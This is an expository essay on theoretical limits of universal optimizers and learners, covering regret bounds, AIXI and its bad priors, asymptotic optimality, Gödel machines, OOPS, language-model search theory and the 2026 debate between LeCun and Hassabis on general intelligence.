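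Extra rivals add little to this bound. For a million planners, it rises from 186 to only 263. If we treated each of the 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits as a planner, and stopped any that ran for too long, the bound would be about 1,860, or less than 0.19 per round. Levin search also has a guarantee against every 1,000-bit program, but with a slowdown of 10^301. Exponential weights doesn't avoid that slowdown, because someone still has to run all the planners to find out how each would have done.

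The guarantee is much weaker if the dispatcher sees only the outcome of the route the van took. The standard bound for that case is √(2 · T · N · ln N). With 1,000 planners and 10,000 rounds, this is about 11,750, which is more than the dispatcher could lose. Even with small regret, the method does badly if all its rivals do. Regret also compares the planners only on the rounds that took place. If late deliveries drive customers away, a different planner would have led to different rounds, and the bound doesn't account for this.

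### Competing with every program that learns

Preetum Nakkiran's *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* applies a similar idea to learning from examples, with all programs as rivals. The user sets a time limit, such as n² steps for n labelled examples. The learner trains each of the first log n programs in a standard list on 99% of the examples. It then tests the predictors on the remaining 1% and returns the one with the fewest errors. With a million examples, it would try about 14 programs. This test replaces a verifier, because no program can prove that a predictor is good, but the held-out examples give an estimate of its error rate.

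For any rival that keeps to the time limit, once n is large enough, the learner's expected error is at most

the rival's error with 0.99n examples + 15 · √(log log n / n).

With a million examples, the extra term is about 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. If the rival's error falls in proportion to 1/n^0.3 as the data grow, the learner's error falls at the same rate, even if nobody knows which rival suits the data.

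Nakkiran explains that this doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems for learning, by which every learner fails on some kind of data, because the choices are made in a different order. Those theorems fix the learner and the number of examples first, and then show that it does badly on some data. Nakkiran fixes the data source and the rival first, and then lets the number of examples grow until the learner does about as well as the rival on that source.

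But "eventually" can be a very long time, because the learner doesn't try the k-th program on its list until it has about e^k examples. A 20-bit program comes after about a million shorter ones, so the learner needs more than 10^400,000 examples to reach it. Nakkiran's examples of rivals include a far longer program, one that contains all 175 billion of GPT-3's settings. Nakkiran calls the learner useless in practice and presents it partly as a warning against judging methods by growth rates alone. If one simple construction already achieves the best possible rates, progress in machine learning must consist of something other than better rates.

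### Does past success justify a method?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz argues that regret bounds solve the problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the 18th century. Hume pointed out that we cannot justify expecting the future to resemble the past by noting that it always has, since this assumes what it is supposed to prove. In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Schurz proposes *meta-induction*, which bases each prediction on the methods that have predicted best so far, much as exponential weights does. Its regret per round provably approaches zero in every possible world, including one where the future is nothing like the past, so in the long run it is optimal among all the methods a person has access to. Ordinary induction has so far predicted better than rivals such as fortune-telling, so Schurz concludes that meta-induction justifies continuing to use it.

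Wolpert replies that the no-free-lunch theorems still apply, so meta-induction predicts no better than any other method when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible futures. He accepts the regret bounds but interprets them as a limited free lunch, which comes from how the errors of different methods are related rather than from fewer errors on average.

For example, suppose the task is to predict 10,000 bits, one at a time, and there are two rivals, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. Averaged over all possible sequences, exponential weights and both rivals each make 5,000 errors. But either rival could be wrong all 10,000 times. The better of the two makes at most 5,000 errors on any sequence, and the regret bound for two rivals is about 59, so the expected errors of exponential weights never exceed about 5,059. It makes far fewer than 5,000 errors on sequences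 that consist mostly of one digit. Since its average over all sequences is exactly 5,000, it must average slightly more than that on the others.

Schurz also objects to the uniform average. If all sequences of 10,000 bits are equally likely, a sequence has a 95% chance of containing between 4,900 and 5,100 ones, so the average is mostly over sequences with nothing to learn. Schurz prefers to treat every *proportion* of ones as equally likely, which makes induction successful on average. Wolpert answers that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this alternative. Those experiments do support the uniform weighting for systems like a gas in a box, but it is hard to see why they should determine the right weighting for every subject people make predictions about.

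Schurz's first step doesn't depend on this dispute, because a regret bound holds for each sequence separately, without averaging. The bound gives anyone who wants to avoid falling far behind the best available method a good reason to prefer meta-induction to committing to a single method. The second step is weaker, because the bound only limits total regret over many predictions. It doesn't guarantee that the method with the best record will be right next time, or that any of the available methods will be right often.

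## Can an agent do well in every environment?

A dispatcher who overloads the van today may have fewer customers next month. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the most ambitious proposal for a universal method that accounts for such lasting consequences.

In each cycle of Hutter's setting, an *agent* acts, and its *environment* responds with an observation and a numerical reward. A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything that has happened so far. The agent should follow the policy with the highest expected total reward, but it doesn't know which environment it is in and has only one run in which to find out.

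### Planning for every possible program

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, treats every program that could be producing the agent's observations as a possible environment. In each cycle, AIXI discards the programs that conflict with what has happened so far. It then takes the next action of the policy p with the highest value of

Σ 2^(−l(q)) · R(p, q),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, l(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(p, q) is the total future reward that p would receive if q were the environment. As in the universal distribution, each extra bit halves a program's weight.

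Suppose only two programs remain, and the second is two bits longer, so their weights are 80% and 20%. In the first, customers tolerate late deliveries, so overloading the van earns $10,000 over the agent's lifetime and careful loading earns $8,000. In the second, late deliveries drive customers away, so overloading earns $2,000 and careful loading still earns $8,000. Overloading earns $8,400 on average, so AIXI overloads the van. If the second program were one bit shorter, the weights would be 2/3 and 1/3. Overloading would then earn about $7,300 on average, and AIXI would load carefully.

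No computer can run AIXI, because it needs the output of every program, including programs that may never finish. Hutter designed a version called AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. In each cycle, every program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because a program could be chosen for an inflated estimate, AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only programs proven never to overestimate their reward, as calculated with AIXI's own weights.

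Each cycle takes about 2^l · t steps. For programs of 1,000 bits, a cycle takes about 10^301 times as long as running one of them, the same factor as in Levin search. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, about 10^3,018 steps for proofs of up to 10,000 bits (about 1,250 characters).

In return, AIXItl's reward estimate in each cycle is at least as high as that of any rival program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof that it does not overestimate its reward. The guarantee covers only provable estimates, so a program that acts well but cannot justify its actions may never be chosen. Hutter also warns that one program may be unable to continue another's plan, just as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game.

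### A score for all environments

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. Only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1 count.

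IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A simple learner does better by keeping a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. It takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It still misses easy patterns, such as an environment that gives a reward only when the agent alternates between two actions.

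AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this isn't independent evidence in its favour, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations. The score is incomputable, so in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test by approximating it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason for the measure's weights.

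### Two doors

Hutter uses an example to show that no policy can come close to the best possible total reward in every environment. Suppose the agent's first action is to go through one of two doors, A or B, which then locks behind it. In one environment, A leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and B to a reward of 0. In another, the rewards are swapped.

Over 1,000 cycles, an agent that chooses A gets 1,000 points in the first environment and none in the second. Tossing a coin gives an average of 500 in each. No policy can guarantee an average above 500 in both, because its expected totals in the two environments add up to 1,000. Someone who knew the environment would get 1,000, so the agent's regret is at least half a point per cycle in at least one of the environments, however long it runs. Exponential weights can do better in its own setting because a bad choice there affects only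 one round.

Real environments also contain traps. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good before it can learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in ability to survive, as animals have reflexes and children have protectors.

Sensible behaviour can also lead an agent into a trap. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note and each "no" loses it, but anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note gets shot. A player who has learned the pattern would say "yes" to that note, while a dim player who hasn't noticed it might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed, whether or not those actions succeed.

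Similarly, Hutter suggests counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. By that measure, an agent that chose the wrong door has made one mistake in 1,000 cycles. This is a fair way to judge an agent that couldn't have known better, but the reward is still lost.

### A badly chosen reference machine

AIXI's weights depend on the choice of reference machine. When the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

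Let π be any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter imagine an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect while the agent follows π, but gives no reward after the first deviation. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of, say, 99%, and divides the remaining 1% among all environments in the usual way. If the maximum total reward is 1, AIXI expects at most 0.01 from deviating, so it follows π for as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

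The agent cannot correct this belief through experience. While it follows π, the threatening environment produces the same observations as the ordinary mixture, so its weight stays at 99%. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI then sticks to π and does worse than random guessing. It avoids this only if it maximizes the next reward alone, because a later punishment then has no effect on its choice.

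Another machine gives every policy the same expected reward under AIXI's prior during a lifetime of m cycles. Every program on this machine begins with m bits, one per cycle, and a 1 swaps the agent's two possible actions before they take effect. All settings of these bits are equally likely, so neither action has an advantage on average, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

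The intelligence measure has the same weakness. Suppose its reference machine gives 99% of the weight to an environment where an agent gets a reward of 0 forever if it starts with AIXI's first action, and a reward of 1 forever if it starts with any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01. With another reference machine, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, so Pareto optimality doesn't exclude any. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. At some point the two must act differently after the same history. Take an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π would do and 0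 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there, so it cannot be at least as good everywhere.

### Doing well eventually

A weaker hope is that the agent will eventually learn to act well. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) distinguish two versions. A *strongly* asymptotically optimal agent's expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current situation, in every environment of some class. For a *weakly* optimal agent, only the average shortfall over time has to approach zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become increasingly rare. They studied all computable environments without randomness, and agents that give less weight to later rewards.

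They proved that no policy is strongly optimal for this class. In one environment, the button "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and the button "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop pressing "down" many times in a row. Another environment looks the same up to that point, but after it, a long enough run of "down" makes that button give 1 from then on. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, a run of 29 is long enough. The agent never tries such a run, so it never discovers that it could do better.

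An agent can be weakly optimal if it looks a fixed distance ahead, as it does when rewards lose 1% of their value per step of delay. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a list of possible environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its experience so far. At step k it also starts, with probability 1/k, a burst of random actions that lasts about log k steps. With natural logarithms, it spends only about 100 of its first million steps exploring, but the bursts keep getting longer, so it eventually tests every plan that matters within its horizon.

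An agent that looks further ahead as it ages may have no weakly optimal policy. Suppose that at step t, half of the value it places on the future lies in the next t steps. Some environments then reward exploration only if it lasts as long as the agent has already lived. An agent that kept exploring for that long would spend too much of its life doing so, and Lattimore and Hutter proved that no weakly optimal policy exists in this case.

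AIXI isn't even weakly optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it was, but in 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that no agent of this type is, whatever its starting weights, because every such agent eventually stops exploring in some environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

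An agent that explores at random can achieve even the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent with a limited horizon that succeeds with probability 1 and explores less and less often. The impossibility proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only agents whose history fully determines their next action.

But an agent can fully meet all these guarantees even after it falls into a trap. Once it has gone through the wrong door, nothing it does makes any difference, so every action is optimal. Leike and Hutter add that a weakly optimal agent, because it must learn every environment, has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

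Success is easier in environments without traps. Hutter reports that if some policy approaches the best possible average reward in every environment of a class, whatever has happened before, then an AIXI-like agent that considers only that class does too. This result applies to repeated games, and to environments with a fixed number of situations, any of which the agent can always return to. An optimistic agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that its experience hasn't ruled out. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, found that for any finite class of environments, such an agent eventually acts optimally at every step, even where AIXI-like agents can fail.

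### Patterns that a predictor cannot learn

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent is incomputable, and they proved that every deterministic weakly optimal agent must be. For any computable deterministic policy, a slightly longer program can act as an environment that simulates the policy and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent chooses a different action. An agent following the policy then gets no reward, although a reward of 1 was available at every step.

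Hilary Putnam had used the same trick to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which Putnam thought aimed at a universal learning machine.

Suppose a predictor always guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. To defeat it, we make each digit the opposite of its guess. It first guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 again. The result is the simple pattern 101010…, but the predictor gets every digit wrong. The sequences that defeat other predictors are usually less simple.

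Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence, because the program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for reversing its guesses. A predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a program of up to 10,000 bits must therefore be about 10,000 bits long itself, apart from a constant. A slightly longer predictor is enough, because it only needs to store how many programs of up to 10,000 bits keep printing digits forever, but no general method can find that number.

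Mathematicians also can't always prove that a predictor is powerful. Suppose they could prove from some set of axioms, for very large n, that a certain predictor learns all sequences with programs of up to n bits. A short program could then search through all proofs from those axioms until it found this one, and print the predictor. But a predictor that learns all those sequences must be too complex for a short program to print. Legg estimates that such proofs become impossible when n is around 1,000. He points out that the results also apply to computable agents, because they have to predict rewards.

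These limits matter less than they seem to. Legg also proved that one short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a complex predictor. However, the short predictor is itself very slow, since it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. If we also limit the predictor's time, it fails on the sequence that reverses each of its guesses, which takes hardly any longer to compute than the guesses themselves.

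### A program that proves its own improvements

An agent could start with a mediocre policy and improve it, but Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, observes that testing a policy properly may take the agent's whole life, leaving no time to switch to another. His Gödel machine instead changes its policy when it has proved that the change is an improvement.

One part of the machine's program interacts with the environment while another searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each computation, the goal, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the machine's initial program. The search looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected value than continuing to run the current one. When the search finds both, the machine switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the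 proof search and the goal, but it can change the goal only if the change is better by the standard of the old goal.

For example, suppose the machine controls an agent that has no food, and the shops close in half an hour. It may be easy to prove that leaving now is better than waiting, even if the best route is still unknown. The machine can make that small change and work out the rest later.

Schmidhuber proved that each switch is optimal in a particular sense. The machine switches only after proving that switching is better than continuing to search, which includes the chance of finding a better program later. If the axioms are consistent, it cannot prove this when continuing to search would be better. It therefore never accepts a small improvement that would prevent a larger one it could have expected to find.

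This guarantee covers only the switches the machine makes. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that in some environments it will never prove one. It then keeps its initial policy and wastes the time it spent searching for proofs. If the goal is expected reward, the axioms must also assign probabilities to environments. A Gödel machine with no information about the two doors cannot prove that either is the better choice. If its axioms instead give high probability to a threatening environment like Leike and Hutter's, it will conclude that it should act as timidly as AIXI.

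### Is AIXI an ideal to approximate?

Hutter defends AIXI without claiming that it succeeds everywhere. Statisticians often call a strategy for playing slot machines optimal if it maximizes expected winnings, assuming all payout rates were equally likely at the start. In the same sense, AIXI is optimal by construction for anyone who accepts its starting weights. Leike and Hutter agree that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but they call it a relative theory because a different reference machine gives a different AIXI. The disagreement is therefore about whether anything justifies choosing one set of weights over another.

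One could require the reference machine and some ordinary computer to imitate each other with short interpreters. This excludes machines with complicated biases, but not the most worrying machine, which gives 99% of the weight to the threatening environment. By Leike and Hutter's figures, that machine can imitate the ordinary computer with only 7 extra bits. For the ordinary computer to imitate that machine, the interpreter must include a description of the policy π, which is very short if the policy is "do nothing". As Leike and Hutter point out, the requirement also leaves open which computer counts as ordinary. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting each machine according to how easily the others can imitate it, but no stable set of weights exists.

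Orseau's result holds for all starting weights, so a better machine would not remove every difficulty. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* finds that no computable approximation of the predictor inside AIXI behaves like the exact version in the long run, so it is also unclear what approximating the ideal would involve. Sterkenburg also criticizes the claim that Solomonoff's method is a useful ideal for developing machine learning.

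AIXI's most secure achievement is stating the problem precisely. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem exactly. AIXI's formula defines any task with a reward, once somebody has chosen the weights. An engineer building a warehouse robot can choose the weights from what is known about warehouses and fence off the stairs before the robot starts to explore.

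## How close do trained AI systems come to a general optimizer?

An engineer can give a warehouse robot good starting weights because people know a lot about warehouses. A system could also acquire such knowledge from the problems it has solved. Levin search doesn't do this. It may take up to 4 · 2^(l(p)) times as long as a solver p with l(p) bits of code, and this factor doesn't shrink as it solves more problems. Today's AI systems learn from an enormous record of earlier work before they start on a new problem, and a single system can write programs, improve schedules and prove theorems.

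### Shorter codes for familiar ideas

*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), a paper from the mid-1980s that went online much later, proposes using experience to speed up Levin search. Levin search gives each program a share of the time that depends only on its length. Solomonoff replaced this share with a probability P(p) based on what has worked before. If program p solves the new problem in t steps, the search takes fewer than 4 · t/P(p) steps, so doubling the probability of the right program halves this upper bound.

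Suppose a programming language has 64 equally likely instructions, so each takes six bits and a routine of ten instructions takes 60. If earlier solutions often contain this routine, the machine can give it a name with probability 1/256, which takes eight bits. This saves 52 bits, so the search reaches a program that uses the routine once about 4.5 × 10^15 times sooner. The original instructions now share the remaining probability, so a program of 100 instructions that doesn't use the routine takes about 1.5 times as long to find. Experience can therefore speed up the search enormously on problems that resemble earlier ones, while slowing it slightly on the rest.

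The machine still has to reach each new solution from what it already knows. Solomonoff later recommended *training sequences*, series of problems designed to put problem-solving information into the machine. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he describes a "Baby Machine" that starts with very simple problems and uses their solutions to guide its search on harder ones. He adds that faster computers make training sequences easier to write, because the machine can make larger jumps from one problem to the next.

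### Learning to solve the Towers of Hanoi

Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system of this kind, OOPS, and described it in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. OOPS permanently stores every program that solves a problem. On the next problem, it spends half its time extending the latest successful program and the other half trying fresh programs. Any program can call the stored ones, or copy and edit them. It can also redirect the search by changing the probabilities of later instructions in its own code. Old solutions can't slow the search much, because half the time still goes to fresh programs. OOPS takes at most about eight times as long as an ideal search that never gives a program more than its fair share of the time.

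Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a very short program can solve the puzzle for any n. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

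In a week on a personal computer, OOPS could not solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks. Schmidhuber therefore gave it an easier exercise first, writing n 1s followed by n 2s, for every n up to 30. For the first five values, OOPS found clumsy programs, each longer than the last. At n = 6, after about 0.3 days, it found a short program that calls itself and works for any n. Back on the puzzle, it took another two to three days to find a program of ten instructions that works for any number of disks. All 60 tasks, 30 of each kind, took about four days.

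The first three of the ten instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions that OOPS had used in the number-writing program. The other seven contain the procedure for the puzzle. The whole program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^−11. Without the earlier solution, the seven instructions alone would have had a probability of 4.5 × 10^−14, about 2,000 times lower. Schmidhuber estimates that the earlier solution made the search roughly 1,000 times faster, so it took a few days instead of several years.

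Human knowledge also contributed a great deal. Schmidhuber chose an exercise that teaches a program to call itself, a skill the puzzle requires. He supplied instructions for moving a disk and for swapping the roles of two pegs, and raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. The experiment shows that the right experience can shrink the constant, but OOPS didn't have to find that experience itself.

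Schmidhuber also calculated how much new code such a search could ever find at once. A computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limit of speed, might take about a minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. An additional 300-bit program of this type would remain out of reach for centuries, although 300 bits is less than 40 characters of ordinary code. The rest of a long solution has to come from earlier solutions or from the problem itself.

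### When the searcher is a language model

A language model writes text one token at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities that depend on the text so far. This isn't running a program in the ordinary sense. When the model reasons before answering, its text mixes instructions, results and comments. Achille and Soatto extend Levin's theorem to systems like this.

Achille and Soatto first need a measure of time that accounts for the chance of success. Suppose the task is to find a 20-bit password. One method tries all 2^20 possibilities, about a million. Another guesses the first ten bits at random and tries the 1,024 possibilities for the rest. Its runs are 1,024 times shorter, but only one in 1,024 succeeds, so it is no better. They therefore measure a solution that takes T steps and has probability q by its *proper time*, T/q.

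A computer can find the solution in about 2T/q steps by treating the model's possible texts as a tree and always extending the unfinished text with the lowest T/q. This is safer than sampling one complete attempt after another, because a single attempt may never end. The universal solver is therefore the model together with a search procedure and a verifier, not the model alone.

Achille and Soatto prove that if a trained AI system can propose and run any program, it is slower than any solver A by at most a constant factor, proportional to 1/P(A), where P(A) is the probability that the system proposes A. This is Levin's guarantee with learned probabilities in place of program lengths. Researchers disagree about whether today's models can run any program, and the answer depends partly on what tools and outside memory a model has.

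Their main theorem is that

log₂(speed-up) = the information that the training data share with the solution.

If training raises the probability of a T-step solution from q to q′, its proper time falls from T/q to T/q′, so the search becomes q′/q times faster. Achille and Soatto define the shared information as the logarithm of this ratio, which is also the number of bits that training removes from the solution's code. For example, raising the probability from 2^−60 to 2^−20 corresponds to 40 bits of shared information and makes the search about a trillion times faster. A hint in the prompt works the same way. Ten relevant bits make the search 1,024 times faster, which cuts a 17-hour search to about one minute.

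Because the theorem follows directly from the definitions, it doesn't guarantee that any training method will find the useful information. Training on misleading examples can even lower the solution's probability and slow the search. But the theorem does make Solomonoff's idea precise. For problems with a verifier, knowledge changes only how soon a solver finds answers, not which ones it can eventually find.

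The tasks also limit how much a solver can gain from training. Suppose a program of K bits generates all the tasks, independently of one another. Past tasks can then help with a new one only by revealing something about that program, so training saves at most about K bits. Training would be almost useless if the tasks came from the universal distribution, because a few lines define it and a solver that already uses the distribution's weights has nothing more to learn about where the tasks come from. A more complex source allows much larger gains. With K = 1,000, the limit is a speed-up of about 10^301.

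Human writing doesn't seem to have a fixed limit. Measurements suggest that the information shared by two stretches of text keeps growing, roughly as the 0.8th power of their length. Achille and Soatto assume that solutions share information with training data in a similar way. They then get, apart from constant factors,

log₂(speed-up) = T^0.8 − 0.8 · T/n^0.2

for a solution of T tokens and n training tokens. For T = 10,000 and n = 10^12, the first term is about 1,585 bits and the second about 32. Training would then achieve 98% of the possible saving in bits, but the missing 32 bits would still make the search four billion times slower than it could be. Achille and Soatto suggest that about 100,000 training tokens are enough for solutions of this length, and acknowledge that this is too low for a model trained from scratch. By their own formula, the number needed to come within a few bits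 of the limit grows as the fifth power of the solution's length, which gives something like 10^20.

### Brute force without insight

With unlimited time, a solver wouldn't need to learn anything. It could find the best chess move by searching every continuation, or prove a theorem by trying every proof in order. Achille and Soatto call such a solver a *savant*. If an untrained search needs 2^60 steps, a solver with that many steps can reach a perfect score without having learned anything, but one that succeeds in only 2^40 steps must have learned at least 20 bits.

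They conclude that test scores can mislead people about progress, because a higher score may come from more searching instead of more insight. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing power, and penalizing slow solutions during training. This is good advice for comparing two systems on the same test. But the theorem concerns what unlimited computing power would permit, and doesn't show that larger models learn less. Brute force also can't plausibly explain how a system finds long solutions. If the shortest description of a proof takes 1,000 bits, no untrained search will ever reach it, so a system that finds the proof must have got most of those bits from its training or from the problem.

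The theory assumes that a verifier can recognize a correct answer. When answers have scores instead, the solver also has to decide when to stop. Achille and Soatto apply Weitzman's rule for opening boxes, which requires the solver to forecast how much its answer is likely to improve with further thought. It has to learn these forecasts from experience too.

### Evidence from 2026

*optimize_anything* (2026) tests whether one system can match specialized tools in very different fields. The user expresses each problem as a text to improve, such as a program, and supplies a function that scores each version. A search based on a language model then looks for versions with higher scores. The researchers tried the system on six tasks and report results that include the following:

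- On ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, it designed a way of using Google's Gemini Flash model that raised the model's accuracy from 32.5% to 89.5%.
- It found scheduling methods that cut the cost of cloud computing by 40%.
- Of the programs it wrote for graphics processors, 87% matched or beat those in PyTorch, a standard software library.
- It packed 26 circles better than the published solution from AlphaEvolve, an earlier system from Google DeepMind.

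Two further findings help to explain these results. The system improved faster and reached much higher scores when it received useful information besides the score. A black-box optimizer never gets such information, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to a system that does. The system also got better results when it worked on several related problems together than when it worked on each separately with the same budget per problem, and the advantage grew with the number of related problems. Solomonoff predicted this effect, and OOPS demonstrated it on a small scale.

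The researchers call this a general-purpose way of solving problems, a somewhat broader claim than six tasks can support. Each comparison is with particular rivals, and AlphaEvolve is itself a fairly general system built on language models. No experiment can establish performance universality, because that would require a guarantee against every rival on every problem of some kind.

All six tasks also came with a scoring function. Generating many candidates helps little without a way to identify the best one, so these results don't show how well the approach would work on problems where nobody can supply a scoring function.

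### Does the no-free-lunch theorem favour specialists?

Some researchers doubt that generality is a sensible goal. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers human generality an illusion. He points out that people are terrible at chess compared with computers, because they cannot remember enough positions to search through them. LeCun and his colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that AI should specialize too. They want systems that can quickly learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks people cannot.

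Goldfeder and colleagues start their mathematical argument from the no-free-lunch theorem, which they take to mean that no general-purpose method is best for every problem. But under the theorem, specialists, generalists and random search all perform equally well on a uniform average over all functions. Specialists gain an advantage only when some problems are more likely than others in a way that breaks this tie, and a method that suits a wide range of problems can then gain one too. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their goal to useful tasks, and there is no reason to think that these form a class closed under permutation.

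They also reject Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because no system with finite resources could be good at everything computable. But that measure gives simple environments more weight, so a high score doesn't require success in every environment.

Their second argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share. A system that can store a billion bits can learn 1,000 tasks if each needs a million bits of its own. If 900 million bits of common knowledge reduce each task's own requirement to 100 bits, the system can learn a million tasks. A program can also solve infinitely many problems with no additional storage for each, as the ten-instruction program for the Towers of Hanoi does.

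How much tasks have in common is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Goldfeder and colleagues note that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Their best example of specialization is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that purpose. In a 2026 interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun likewise says the models that work well for proteins are specialized, though he mentions a hope for more generic ones.

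But the success of specialized tools doesn't count against a general optimizer that can build them. The general-purpose system *optimize_anything*, for example, wrote specialized programs for graphics processors. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, but they accept that a broad system might match the specialists if it sent each task to a specialized part of itself. A general optimizer could also design a separate machine for each task.

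### Is a Turing machine already general?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he argues that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory their architecture can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

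This argument doesn't justify its step from running programs to learning them. A universal Turing machine can run any program, which is simulation universality. An ordinary laptop can do this too, within the limits of its memory, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. Learning requires finding the right program from data. Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence, however much data it receives.

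The claim becomes true with an extra condition. Levin search eventually finds an answer whenever one exists, provided a verifier is available, and Legg's short predictor eventually learns the sequence if it doesn't take too long to compute. Both methods are far too slow to use.

Goldfeder and colleagues' reply centres on speed and memory. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but argue that even if they were, finite time, memory and attention would still restrict people to a tiny part of all possible problems. They are right that a system may be able to compute something without being able to do it efficiently. For example, OOPS's language could express the program for the Towers of Hanoi from the start, but finding that program took a few days with the earlier exercise and would have taken several years without it. Achille and Soatto prove that a universal solver must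 be able to imitate any Turing machine with only a constant-factor slowdown. So the ability Hassabis describes is necessary for a universal solver, but far from sufficient for a useful one.

The second half of their reply is weaker. Nearly all possible functions are noise that no finite system could store and nobody would want to learn. A machine that surpassed every human expert in every field would also handle only a tiny part of them. Hassabis has a better argument, which is that brains evolved for hunting and gathering have invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. People care about these things and achieved them with limited time and memory.

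### General over which tasks?

Majumdar argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that whether a system counts as an artificial general intelligence depends on the tasks considered, how likely each one is, how performance is measured, and what resources the system may use. Given these choices, Majumdar lists nine conditions the system must meet, including succeeding on most of the tasks, adapting quickly to new ones, and benefiting from earlier ones.

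Majumdar proves that the same system can meet the conditions under one set of probabilities and fail them under another. The proof requires only one task the system does well and one it does badly.

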